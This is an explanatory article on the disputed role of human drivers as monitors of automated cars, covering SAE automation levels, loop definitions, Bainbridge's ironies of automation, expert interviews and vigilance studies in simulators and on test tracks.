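# Can a driver act as a monitor? The disputed role of humans in automated driving

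## What is a driver asked to do when the car drives itself?

Automated driving means using sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a car on public roads. Some systems that carmakers sell under this name only hold a set speed, while others steer, brake, change lanes and stop at red lights. Most can still fail in situations their makers did not design for. Usually the person in the driver's seat, who a moment earlier had no steering or braking to do, then has to notice the failure and correct the car. Researchers, carmakers and regulators disagree about whether people can do this job.

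In a car with no automation, a driver who sees the car drifting towards the lane marking turns the wheel a little, then sees and feels the car come back. The result of each correction guides the next, in what engineers call a feedback loop. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, describe driving as three such loops, one inside another. The innermost loop, moment-to-moment control, runs from milliseconds to seconds and consists of the steering, braking and accelerating that keep the car in its lane and clear of others. In the middle loop, which takes seconds to minutes, the driver notices and responds to objects and events, changes lanes and gets through junctions. The outermost loop, choosing a destination and a route, takes minutes to hours.

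The loops depend on each other. Nobody can steer for long without looking at the road, and drivers have to look more often at high speed, on bends and in dense traffic. Those glances also let them notice that the lorry ahead is braking. Merat and colleagues say that control and monitoring should occur together in manual driving, although lapses happen. Once the car does the steering, the driver can still look, but has lost a fairly strong reason to, because the car no longer drifts out of its lane when they look away.

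### What the levels ask for

SAE International, an engineering body that writes technical standards for vehicles, publishes the usual classification of driving automation systems. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The dispute about drivers as monitors concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4.

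An earlier edition of the standard, from SAE International (2016), relates the levels to the loops. A Level 2 system takes over the innermost loop and the limited detecting and responding that steering and speed control need. From Level 3 upwards, the system also takes over the middle loop and does all the detecting and responding. Deciding where to go is not part of the task at any level.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the middle loop therefore stays largely with the person. Under SAE's table of duties, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, the driver must supervise the system, intervene as necessary, decide when to switch it on or off, and immediately take over the whole driving task whenever the situation requires it. At Level 3, or conditional automation, SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user", who may look away from the road but must drive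 when the car prompts them. At Level 4, the car needs no human fallback as long as it stays within the conditions its makers set.

*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, says that at Level 3 a person may have to drive to keep the trip safe, but at Level 4 only to reach the destination. For Level 2, it states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

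An automation level describes the feature that is switched on at a given moment, so one car can run at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 3 on the next. The common phrase "a Level 3 car" is therefore imprecise. SAE International also uses "role" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean what a person is expected to do under the design, regardless of what that person actually does. In its example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, and stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

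### One motorway journey at three levels

Suppose a driver joins a motorway where a row of cones closes their lane some kilometres ahead, and the car's software cannot deal with them.

The driver first uses a hands-off Level 2 system. BMW's current one steers on motorways at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms the move with a glance, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). A cabin camera checks where the driver is looking. This is a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to assess whether the driver is attentive and gives a warning if not. The driver sits with hands in lap and eyes ahead. When the cones come up, the car may sound an alert or carry on towards them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation* describes the Level 2 driver as ready to take control "with or without warning". An error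 by the automation that comes with no warning to the driver is called a silent failure. Unless a separate safety system steps in, avoiding a collision then depends on the driver seeing the cones and realising that the car will not avoid them.

The same driver would have a different task in slow, heavy traffic with a Level 3 system, such as the Personal Pilot L3 that BMW sold for about two years. When the car detected a suitable stretch of motorway and a speed below 60 km/h, it notified the driver, who could press a button on the steering wheel and turn to something else, according to WHO 13's *BMW offers Level 3 automated driver-assist system in 7-Series*. The system did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in temperatures below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). With a system like this, the car has to detect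 the cones, recognise that its permitted conditions are about to end, and alert the driver with lights and sounds. The driver's return to manual control, prompted or not, is called a take-over. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a Level 3 hand-over is not immediate because an inattentive driver needs some time to get ready. If the driver did not respond, BMW's system brought the car to a controlled standstill.

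The two take-overs differ in what the driver has to take back. Lu, Cabrall and colleagues define a driving state by who steers, who controls speed and who monitors, and they call any change from one state to another a transition. At the cones, the Level 2 driver has to take back steering and speed, but was already supposed to be monitoring. The Level 3 driver has to take back all three, and must start by finding out what is happening on a road they may not have looked at for several minutes.

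With a Level 4 system, the driver could be asleep. The car has to get past the cones or stop safely without relying on the driver to wake up. It may still prompt a person to drive if the rest of the route lies outside its permitted area, but ignoring the prompt would only delay the trip without putting the person in danger.

According to S&P Global, the driver remains responsible at Level 2, but the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active. A driver who switches from a hands-off Level 2 system to a Level 3 system may sit in exactly the same position before and after, even though responsibility has shifted.

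The driving automation available to private buyers in late 2026 is mostly Level 2. This includes Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" and Ford's hands-free BlueCruise, which both require drivers to keep their eyes on the road (TimesLIVE, *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028*, 2026). Level 3 has become scarce. BMW left it off the facelifted 7 Series for lack of demand (Padeanu, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, 2026), and Mercedes paused its system (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). China approved two Level 3 models for sale in December 2025, but they may use the system only on designated roads at up to 50 or 80 km/h (UA.News, *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*). On 3 December, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would sell "a few" of its driverless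 Cybercabs to private buyers that month. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals and work only in certain zones, and Levin reports that Tesla had not yet finished the software an owner would need (*Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*).

### In, on and out of the loop

The SAE levels describe what a design expects of a driver, not the driver's actual state. For that, researchers have long used the phrase "out of the loop". One of its earliest appearances is in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, who did not define it. When researchers applied the phrase to cars, some used it for a driver who no longer physically controls the vehicle, and others for a driver who no longer pays attention to the road. This ambiguity is a problem for research on Level 2, because a driver with hands in lap and eyes on the traffic is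 out of the loop only by the first definition.

Merat and colleagues tried to settle the matter. They belonged to a working group from Europe, North America and Japan that drew on universities and research institutes, on carmakers (General Motors, Nissan, Honda, Volvo and BMW among them) and on the US road-safety regulator. Even these specialists, they report, began with "fundamental differences" over what the loop was. The definitions they arrived at depend on whether the person physically controls the car and whether they monitor the driving situation, which includes what the automation is doing as well as the traffic:

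- In the loop: the driver controls the car and monitors the situation.
- On the loop: the driver does not control the car but does monitor the situation.
- Out of the loop: the driver does not monitor the situation, whether or not they control the car.

The last definition includes a person who steers by hand while reading a text message, so a driver with hands on the wheel is not necessarily in the loop. The group also treated the three states as parts of a continuum. In their example, the car steers but keeps passing forces to the driver's hands through the wheel, which leaves the driver partly in the loop. This is a form of shared control, unlike traded control, in which the driver and car take turns.

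Merat and colleagues tie monitoring to situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters on the road, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They write that attending to the road is not enough. A driver could look straight at the cones, assume that the car will steer round them, and fall short of being on the loop. A camera tracking the driver's eyes would not detect this.

The two sides disagree about the position called "on the loop". A Level 2 design puts the driver in this position and requires them to stay there. Those who think a watching driver is good enough see this as a real safety role, since a person on the loop by definition understands the situation and can step in. Their opponents can accept the definition and still doubt that it describes many drivers for long, because attention tends to fade when people only watch, and someone who has not been steering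 may act late or clumsily when they step in. The definition cannot settle this dispute, and the group did not claim that it could. In 2018 they wrote that people commonly suggested, "currently without concrete evidence", that automation compromises drivers' ability to intervene. This was cautious, given that the same paper cites experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots outside the control loop noticed changes more slowly, but findings about pilots may not apply to motorists. By separating the state from its supposed consequences, the group at least made it possible for researchers to test whether the two are linked.

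Level 3 fits the scheme less neatly. Its designers deliberately take the driver out of the loop, so the driver may read a book. Merat and colleagues nonetheless suspected that such drivers might in practice need to stay on the loop to respond well to a prompt. If so, they would still have to do some of the monitoring that Level 3 was meant to remove.

### Driving, monitoring and not driving

Two British human-factors researchers, Banks and Stanton, name three roles: driver driving, driver monitoring and driver not driving. These correspond roughly to being in, on and out of the loop, and are useful mainly for describing how people move between them. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues describe a Level 2 driver as "hands and feet free" but not necessarily "mind free". Such a driver should switch only between driving and monitoring. Slipping into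 not driving is dangerous because the system cannot cope with every situation.

A driver can go from monitoring to not driving without pressing a button, just by looking at a phone and not looking back at the road. Banks and Stanton modelled the driver and the car as a network of tasks and information, based partly on what drivers had said aloud in an earlier study. They then broke the links that a side task would interrupt, and found that even a momentary side task could change the network's structure dramatically. This result comes from a model and does not show how often such moments end badly.

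Some lapses in monitoring come from distraction, and others from automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has worked well so far. Banks and colleagues expect drivers to become more complacent as they come to see a system as more reliable, so improving a Level 2 system could make its driver a worse monitor. Merat and colleagues would describe a Level 2 driver who is reading messages as out of the loop, and Banks and Stanton would describe them as "not driving". Under SAE's definition, that person is still the driver and still responsible for catching the car's mistakes.

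## What do the two sides claim, and who holds each view?

Making drivers responsible for catching the car's mistakes does not make them able to catch them. Nor does it tell an engineer whether to build a car that depends on their doing so. Arguments about drivers as monitors tend to run three questions together:

- Fact: can people watch a car drive itself and step in early enough when it goes wrong?
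- Responsibility: may a law or a carmaker require them to, and blame them if they fail?
- Design: what should engineers build instead?

Someone can answer one of these questions and stay undecided on the others. A legislator might accept that people monitor imperfectly and still hold them liable, as traffic law already does for lapses in manual driving. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (2016) says that drivers need at least ten seconds to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening. He concludes that vehicle codes telling drivers to be ready to take over impose "a very misguided requirement". His conclusion also depends on the moral premise that the law should not demand what most people cannot do, which is plausible but cannot be tested in a driving simulator.

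Who is held responsible can also change what is worth building. In an interview for *A human factors perspective on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017), Thierry Bellet, a French researcher in cognitive ergonomics, gave the example of a US research programme on automated highways. The programme, which began in the early 1990s, aimed to fit more cars onto each road by letting them drive close together. But if the driver stays responsible and may have to take over, the cars need lower speeds and longer gaps to give the driver time to understand the situation. The road would then carry fewer cars than it does with manual driving. The programme's researchers found no technical obstacle that would stop the project, and concluded that the legal and social obstacles might be harder to solve.

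### The case for the monitor

The main supporters of the watching driver are the carmakers that sell Level 2 systems and the authorities whose rules require the driver to be ready. They express the view in products and regulations more than in academic papers. Written out, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. A driver can delegate steering and speed control and keep the rest of the task.
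2. Watching takes less effort than driving.
3. The capacity this frees can go to the road.
4. The driver rarely needs to intervene.
5. When attention lapses, the car can detect the lapse and correct it.

If all five hold, the car does the tiring part of the driving, and a fresher driver watches for its mistakes. This is worthwhile as long as the driver and the car together do better than the driver alone, even if the driver is an imperfect monitor.

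Level 2 cars already on sale show that delegation is possible, at least mechanically. It is less clear that watching takes less effort than driving. The driver gives up one task but gains another, having to judge the road and also guess how the software will respond to it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

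Carmakers argue that the driver's job is light because the driver rarely needs to intervene. That premise is the one most likely to undermine their case, because psychologists take it to mean that the driver is waiting for something that almost never happens. Both descriptions become more accurate as the software improves.

Carmakers were already acting on the last premise in 2015. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Vehicles* (2015) described a video in which the driver of an Infiniti Q50 switched on cruise control and lane assistance, then climbed into the passenger seat while the car sped down a German autobahn. Carmakers planning more automation were increasingly designing cars to monitor the driver as well as the road. Detecting that a driver is facing forward but thinking about work is much harder than detecting an empty seat.

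The case depends most on the premise that drivers use the attention automation frees up to watch the road. They are no safer if they use it to look at a phone, or don't use it at all. Driver monitoring is meant to correct lapses, but it can do only so much if drivers' attention is usually elsewhere. The premise is also about drivers' habits, so carmakers cannot establish it by showing that an attentive driver could cope. Researchers have to study what owners actually do, as an MIT group later did with drivers using Tesla's Autopilot.

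### The case against

The opposing argument needs fewer premises:

1. People are poor at detecting rare events.
2. Controlling the car is itself what keeps a driver informed about it.
3. Skills fade without use.
4. The moments the car hands back are the hardest ones.

These problems make each other worse. On a clear, straight motorway, the driver gets no practice because the car needs no help. When the car reaches something its software cannot handle, the driver who takes over may be out of practice and only half informed, in a situation that would be difficult even for someone who had been driving all along.

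Poor detection of rare events gets the most attention, but it is not enough to make the case by itself, because people who drive manually also miss rare events. Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial operators, who notice odd behaviour in the variables they use to control the process but may be as bad as anyone at noticing changes in the others. Designers could address most of what the remaining two premises describe. Drivers could practise driving manually, and a car could stop safely instead of handing back control at a difficult moment.

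The argument for keeping the driver active depends most on the claim that controlling the car keeps people aware of what is going on. If this is true, a camera that keeps the driver's eyes on the road will not be enough, because drivers also learn what is going on by controlling the car. Otherwise, an attentive watcher knows as much as a driver, and the remedy is to help people watch better. Those who want to remove the driver altogether don't need this claim, because their argument requires only that watchers fail too often.

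### From control rooms to cars

The warning predates cars that steer themselves. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how people and machines might divide the work in a future American air-traffic-control system. Its most famous page lists six abilities in which humans surpassed the machines of the day and five in which machines surpassed humans. Humans were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines were better at quick, precise responses and repetitive work. On a quick reading, the list seems to support using the driver as a monitor, with the car doing the routine steering and the person handling surprises.

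The rest of the report is less encouraging. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, collected passages that later authors had overlooked. Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. They wrote that a controller could not decide intelligently in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and just before it. They warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand. They wanted people to have an active role in the system, since activity helps people stay alert and keep up with events. They also raised the possibility of having machines monitor people instead and prevent dangerous mistakes.

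The 1951 report already contains most of the modern argument, though as advice. There were few computers then, and its authors were reasoning about systems that nobody had yet built. Fitts said in 1962 that he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list", and Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list well out of date, because sensors and computers now exceed people on many of the items Fitts awarded to humans. That weakens the case for keeping a person to handle surprises more than it weakens the warning that people are poor monitors, since better sensors do not make people better at watching.

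Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, combined the scattered warnings into an argument. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, usually including watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

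Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. An expert who has spent a long time watching may now perform like the beginner and, when the process swings, cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Bainbridge added that someone usually has to take over because something is already wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment.

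Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which includes both the current readings and what the operator has already predicted and decided from earlier ones. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but someone who has to act at once has no time to do so.

Bainbridge also questioned whether people can monitor automation effectively. Citing laboratory studies from around 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver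 may touch the steering wheel to silence a warning without paying attention to the road.

Her most severe objection was that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. The monitor, she wrote, "has been given an impossible task". She summed up the whole problem as the paradox that automation leaves the operator with a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is operating the process at the time.

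Some of this applies poorly to driving. The half-hour limit concerns watching a source on which very little happens, so it may not hold on a busy road. A driver can get a rough picture of the traffic in far less time than it takes to understand a chemical plant. The objection about checking decisions is also weaker, because a driver can see that the car is heading for a row of cones without following the software's calculations. In other ways the driver is worse off. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown acceptable where the operator could leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what was happening, but a driver on a motorway does not have that much time.

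She suggested safeguards rather than an end to automation: alarms on the alarms, automatic shutdown where that was cheap and simple, and a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can recover. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Carmakers have mostly done the opposite, selling such systems to people with an ordinary driving licence.

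Stephen Casner of NASA, Edwin Hutchins of the University of California San Diego and Norman applied the argument to cars in *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016). They question whether watching is effortless, writing in the abstract that automation promises to free the hands but "might demand more from our minds". In the column that announced the paper, Norman said that partial automation lulls drivers into a false sense of security, and that the most dangerous stage comes when the machine does most, but not all, of the job. He noted that airline pilots can take minutes to diagnose a fault, but they are highly trained and have miles of air beneath them, while drivers are badly trained and may have only a fraction of a second. A car at 60 mph covers about 900 feet in the ten seconds Norman cites.

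Norman does not say in the column which study the ten-second figure comes from. He also argues that drivers will seldom have to help, because there is only about one death per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads. This is weak evidence, since a death rate for human drivers does little to show how often particular software will need correcting. Norman's argument applies much better to a system that fails once a year than to one that drifts out of its lane once an hour, which gives its driver plenty of practice at catching it.

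### What twelve researchers thought in 2015

In April and May 2015, Kyriakidis and colleagues interviewed twelve specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and other systems. Each had worked in the field for more than ten years, and the average was nineteen. The interviews used 35 questions and lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The specialists then revised the written versions of their own views.

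Marieke Martens, of the University of Twente and the Dutch research organisation TNO, was the bluntest: "I do not believe in SAE Level 2." She said drivers cannot pay attention to both the road and the automation's status for long periods. She would have kept Level 2 for testing, with expert drivers or technicians judging whether a system was ready for Level 3. She thought a Level 2 system would work well for ordinary buyers only if it was already reliable enough for Level 3, and so hardly needed a monitor.

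Bart van Arem, a transport modeller at Delft, came closest to the view that drivers can act as monitors. He expected automated cars on motorways within ten years, with drivers supervising them and intervening if required, and he wanted research into keeping those drivers alert. But he hardly endorsed this arrangement. He pointed out that people who have to supervise cannot do much else, so they gain little and may not want to buy the car. He would have invested in systems that let the driver do other things and can bring the car to a safe state without help.

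Klaus Bengler, a psychologist in Munich who had worked at BMW, took a middle position. He called constant monitoring unrealistic, but proposed working out how long the driver of an automated car could look away and permitting that. Manual drivers already glance at the dashboard or out of a side window without trouble. His approach makes the factual question much easier to study, because researchers can measure how long drivers can safely look away with each system without having to decide whether people in general can monitor.

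Nick Reed, of Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, doubted Level 3. He said engineers could build such a car, but it was unrealistic to expect a driver to stay alert and quickly regain awareness of the situation when prompted to take over. He also argued that if a car could deal safely with a driver who ignored the prompt, full automation could not be far off. Maxime Flament, of the European transport body ERTICO, thought for similar reasons that Level 3 might never reach the market. He said companies would not risk it unless the car could make itself safe when nobody responded. Level 3 did reach the market, and BMW's version had the safeguard Flament had in mind, an automatic stop if the driver did not respond. Reed's inference looks weaker, because a car that could stop safely in a slow motorway queue turned out to be far from able to drive everywhere.

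Neville Stanton, then at Southampton, distinguished foreground automation, which takes over the driving, from background automation, which lets the person drive and steps in when something goes wrong. Anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking are background systems. He preferred engineers to concentrate on these until foreground automation had matured. His view is close to the 1951 idea of machines that monitor people. He said automated cars would make sense only once drivers no longer had to drive, supervise the driving or accept liability for it.

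In their summary, Kyriakidis and colleagues report agreement that a system could be unsafe if it takes the driving away from people but still needs them to supervise and take over. None of the twelve presented constant watching as a good use of a driver. But their views may not cover the whole dispute, since nine belonged to the same European research project, no carmaker took part, and all twelve became co-authors of the paper. The agreement that such a system "could be unsafe" also leaves open how unsafe it would be, and compared with what.

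### Why has the warning not changed?

In October 2015, a few months after the interviews, Tesla released Autopilot, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time. Kyriakidis and colleagues saw in this a disconnect between academic research and industry. They also admitted that their own recommendations hardly differed from older lessons, and quoted the 1951 report's remark that "men, on the whole, are poor monitors". They suggested two reasons why the field had conveyed the same message for decades, without choosing between them. Perhaps it was making little fundamental progress while technology advanced, or perhaps its proper job was to give a consistent warning whenever a disruptive kind of automation was about to arrive.

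Norman's verdict on the years since Bainbridge was "Nothing has changed". That may be right about human attention, in which case it is reasonable to repeat the warning. But the warning is so general that it is hard to get wrong. It leaves out how many failures a driver will miss, after how long, and with which system, so a carmaker can agree with all of it and still release the product. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) raises a different complaint, that the field treats variation in how people perform as a liability to remove or control, although few of its own solutions would work without it. Applied to cars, this is a reason to value drivers who can adapt to the unexpected, but it does not show that they will be paying attention when something unexpected happens.

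The managers Bainbridge described used a logbook to keep operators attentive, whereas a modern Level 2 car may have a camera pointed at the driver's face. Only evidence, not a repetition of her argument, can settle whether the camera solves the problem she raised or is just a better logbook.

### Keep the driver driving, or remove the driver

Critics of using the driver as a monitor agree on the problem but recommend opposite designs. Some would keep the driver in control and have the automation assist, as in Stanton's background systems and the "co-piloting" systems that Bellet listed among his promising options. A more ambitious version has the driver and car steer together through the same wheel, which raises its own difficulties in the debate over shared control.

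Others would remove the human from the driving task. Jan Andersson, of Sweden's road research institute, said that going directly to Level 5 would bring the most benefit because it would avoid most of the human and legal problems of the levels in between, although he thought gradual deployment more realistic. He also asked who would want automation if they stayed liable for a system they could only partly control. Bellet suggested a more limited version, with full automation only in dedicated lanes or long tunnels, where the driver would have no responsibility. Norman was impatient with partial automation and leaned the same way, titling a 2015 article "We Need Automation Sooner, Not Later". His co-authors Casner and Hutchins instead worked towards minimum training standards for people who drive partially automated cars, in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019). The three had agreed on what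 was wrong, but they did not all propose the same remedy, and training drivers makes sense only if they will be supervising automation for some time.

How long drivers will need to monitor automated cars depends partly on whether each level of automation leads to the next. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, most people accept that Level 4 might lead naturally to Level 5, but they disagree about the step from Level 2 to Level 3, and more loudly about the step from Level 3 to Level 4. A carmaker can defend human monitoring as a temporary necessity if each level does prepare for the next. Otherwise, the industry could spend years perfecting supervised cars without getting any closer to one that can drive unsupervised.

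This disagreement is easy to miss because people use the word "loop" differently. Several of the twelve researchers said that drivers should stay "in the loop" unless the car permanently takes over everything. Under the definition Merat and colleagues later gave, that would rule out Level 2, where the driver is at best "on the loop". But many people would also call a driver who watches the road and can brake at any moment a vital part of the loop. On that reading, the statement describes Level 2 quite well, so a carmaker and one of its critics could both agree with it.

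In *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving* (2015), Louw, Merat and Jamson suspected that this ambiguity caused part of the dispute. They described one group that wants drivers to stay engaged and in the loop so that they can resume control when the system reaches its limits, and another that thinks nobody should expect drivers to monitor the road continuously.

Louw and colleagues tried to separate the effects of physical control from those of attention to the road, using a desktop simulator and sixteen drivers aged 19 to 26. Each drove behind another car on a motorway in three conditions: steering by hand, watching while the car drove itself, and reading aloud from a tablet while it did. After a minute, the car in front changed lane and revealed a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead. In the automated conditions, a beep announced that the automation had switched off. Drivers began to steer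 later and swerved harder after automation than in manual driving, whether they had been watching or reading. The researchers concluded that the most important factor was whether the driver had been physically controlling the car.

This only weakly supports the premise that the opposing case most needs. With only sixteen people, the lack of a clear difference between watching and reading does not show that watching is useless. Nobody hit the stationary vehicle in any condition, despite having less than Norman's ten seconds, but the beep and the repeated trials will have taught them what to expect. The automated stretches also lasted only one minute. A person who can watch attentively for that long may not manage it for an hour, so Louw and colleagues asked for tests after longer periods.

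## Does attention fade when people only watch?

The drivers in Louw and colleagues' simulator watched the road for one minute at a time. Psychologists have studied much longer watches since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators searching for submarines missed faint echoes late in their shifts. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist in Cambridge, built a two-hour test that reduced the job to waiting for a rare signal. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and had to press a key when it took a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour.

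In Mackworth's 1948 results, volunteers missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare events the vigilance decrement, and the half-hour limit that Bainbridge applied to control rooms comes from this research. The drop came early and then levelled off. At the end of two hours, volunteers were still watching and caught nearly three-quarters of the signals, though that rate would be poor for a safety device.

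The driver of a good Level 2 car can't count on another signal within a few minutes, as Mackworth's volunteers usually could. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested something closer to the driver's situation by having people monitor an automated system that failed only once. Each person either caught the failure or missed it, as a driver would on a motorway. People who had to run other tasks at the same time missed the failure more often when it came late in a half-hour session than when it came in the first ten minutes.

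### Stopped cars on a foggy road

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested sustained attention in a driving simulator. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society gives the details in *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). For 40 minutes, 22 young adults monitored a simulated self-driving car. Other cars had stopped at junctions along the road, and the drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one in a dangerous position, which the automation could not detect. They caught 30 per cent fewer of these at the end of the drive than at the beginning, and tended to react more slowly. They also called the task difficult and stressful.

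Greenlee concluded that expecting reliable supervision from drivers was "untenable", which is a strong conclusion to draw from 22 people and a hard visual test. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the road* that drivers in one of Greenlee's experiments could see each hazardous car for only 200 milliseconds. A real obstacle on a clear day usually stays in view for several seconds, so a driver whose mind wanders for a moment still has time to notice it.

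The same three researchers ran a larger version in 2019, with sixty drivers averaging about twenty years old. The simulated car travelled at 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog. Half the drivers passed a stopped car every two seconds and the others every four seconds, and each car was visible for about a third of a second. Roughly one in nineteen stuck out into the lane, by 38 centimetres. Detection of these cars fell again, by between 6 and 20 per cent from the first ten minutes to the last, depending on how demanding the version was. Nearly all the fall came between the first ten minutes and the second, much as in Mackworth's results.

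Drivers who press the button less often may have become worse at telling a dangerous car from a safe one, or they may still see the difference but have become more reluctant to respond. Psychologists separate the two by also counting false alarms, which here were presses for safe cars. Both changes occurred in the 2019 experiment. The reluctance may partly come from the design, because one car in ten was dangerous in the practice drive, and drivers could have learned during the main drive that hazards were now rarer. The design doesn't explain the loss of ability as easily. But Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani, who separated the possible causes of the decrement in 2021, found little evidence that people lose the ability to tell signals apart. They put more weight on reluctance and momentary lapses of attention. A lapse is just as dangerous to a driver approaching a row of cones, but a well-timed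 alert could end it.

In Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert until the systems are completely reliable, and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". But nobody in the 2018 or 2019 experiments drove by hand, so neither experiment could show that automation caused the decline. Greenlee's team later compared manual and automated driving, using the same 40-minute task for both. Scanlon and colleagues report that drivers detected a smaller share of hazards as the task went on in both conditions. Only the drivers of the automated car became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars, and only they raised more and more false alarms.

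Driving manually therefore does not stop attention from fading, though it seems to protect drivers' judgement of what is on the road. The 30 per cent fall reported in 2018 was also not caused by automation, because manual drivers would probably have missed more hazards by the end too.

### Too little to do, or too much?

Psychologists have two rival explanations for why people get worse at watching. One is underload, or having too little to do. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* describes one version, in which an undemanding task leaves the driver under-aroused, bored and thinking about something else. In another version, which Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002, a person's mental capacity shrinks to fit an easy task, so less is available when driving suddenly becomes harder. McWilliams and Ward (2021) point out in *Underload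 on the Road* that motorways are already monotonous and that automation leaves the driver even less to engage with.

According to the overload explanation, attention fades because watching is hard work. The driver has to judge whether each thing on the road is a hazard, without a break, and this uses up mental resources faster than they recover.

These explanations lead to opposite advice. If drivers are underloaded, an extra task related to the road should help them stay attentive for longer. If they are overloaded, the same task should make the decline worse, and they need rest breaks or fewer things to check. A carmaker that acted on the wrong explanation could make drivers less attentive.

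Greenlee's team designed the 2019 experiment to decide between the overload and underload theories. They varied how often stopped cars appeared and whether drivers could predict which side of the road they would be on. Drivers detected fewer hazards in the harder versions, and the team concluded that overload was the likely cause. This is a weak test, because almost anyone would expect people to judge cars less well when twice as many go past. The theories make different predictions mainly about the decline over time, which did not differ significantly between the versions, although the difference was in the direction expected from overload. Even the easiest version showed drivers a new car every four seconds, which is much busier than an empty motorway at night, so the experiment had little chance of detecting underload.

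Researchers who used quieter drives have tended to favour underload. Körber and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, argue that monotony and passive watching can also cause the decrement, without depleting the driver's mental resources. Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018) had people drive a Tesla Model S with and without Autopilot. With Autopilot on, drivers showed less physiological activation and responded more slowly to a detection task. This is consistent with underload, but comparing the two conditions does not show whether attention faded during the drive.

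### What brain recordings add

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It lets researchers look for changes in attention without waiting for a driver to miss something, which makes it attractive for studying rare failures.

Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *From Driver to Supervisor*, used the method on a test track instead of in a simulator. Thirty people who had never used automated cars each made three drives of about 17 minutes in a prototype. They drove manually on one, supervised the car as a Level 2 system on another, and rode in it as a Level 3 system on the third. Headphones played hundreds of sounds that the drivers could ignore, including laughter and helicopters. The brain produces a small electrical response about a third of a second after an unexpected sound, and researchers use this response to estimate how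 much attention the sound received. It averaged 1.44 microvolts in manual driving, 1.05 at Level 2 and 0.92 at Level 3.

Supervising drivers appeared to pay less attention to their surroundings. Their weaker responses could mean that they had disengaged (underload) or that supervising had used up their attention (overload), and Figalová and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Several earlier simulator studies found the opposite, with stronger responses during automated driving than during manual driving. Figalová and colleagues suggest that the simulators, or the novelty of automation for their own drivers, may explain the difference.

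They also staged a single fault, in which a safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift slowly to the right. This happened about seven minutes into the Level 2 drive, far sooner than Bainbridge's half-hour, and six of the thirty drivers did not correct it. Some of them may have noticed the drift but left it to the safety driver, since it posed no immediate danger. Still, the experimenters had told them minutes earlier to supervise constantly and intervene if the system failed.

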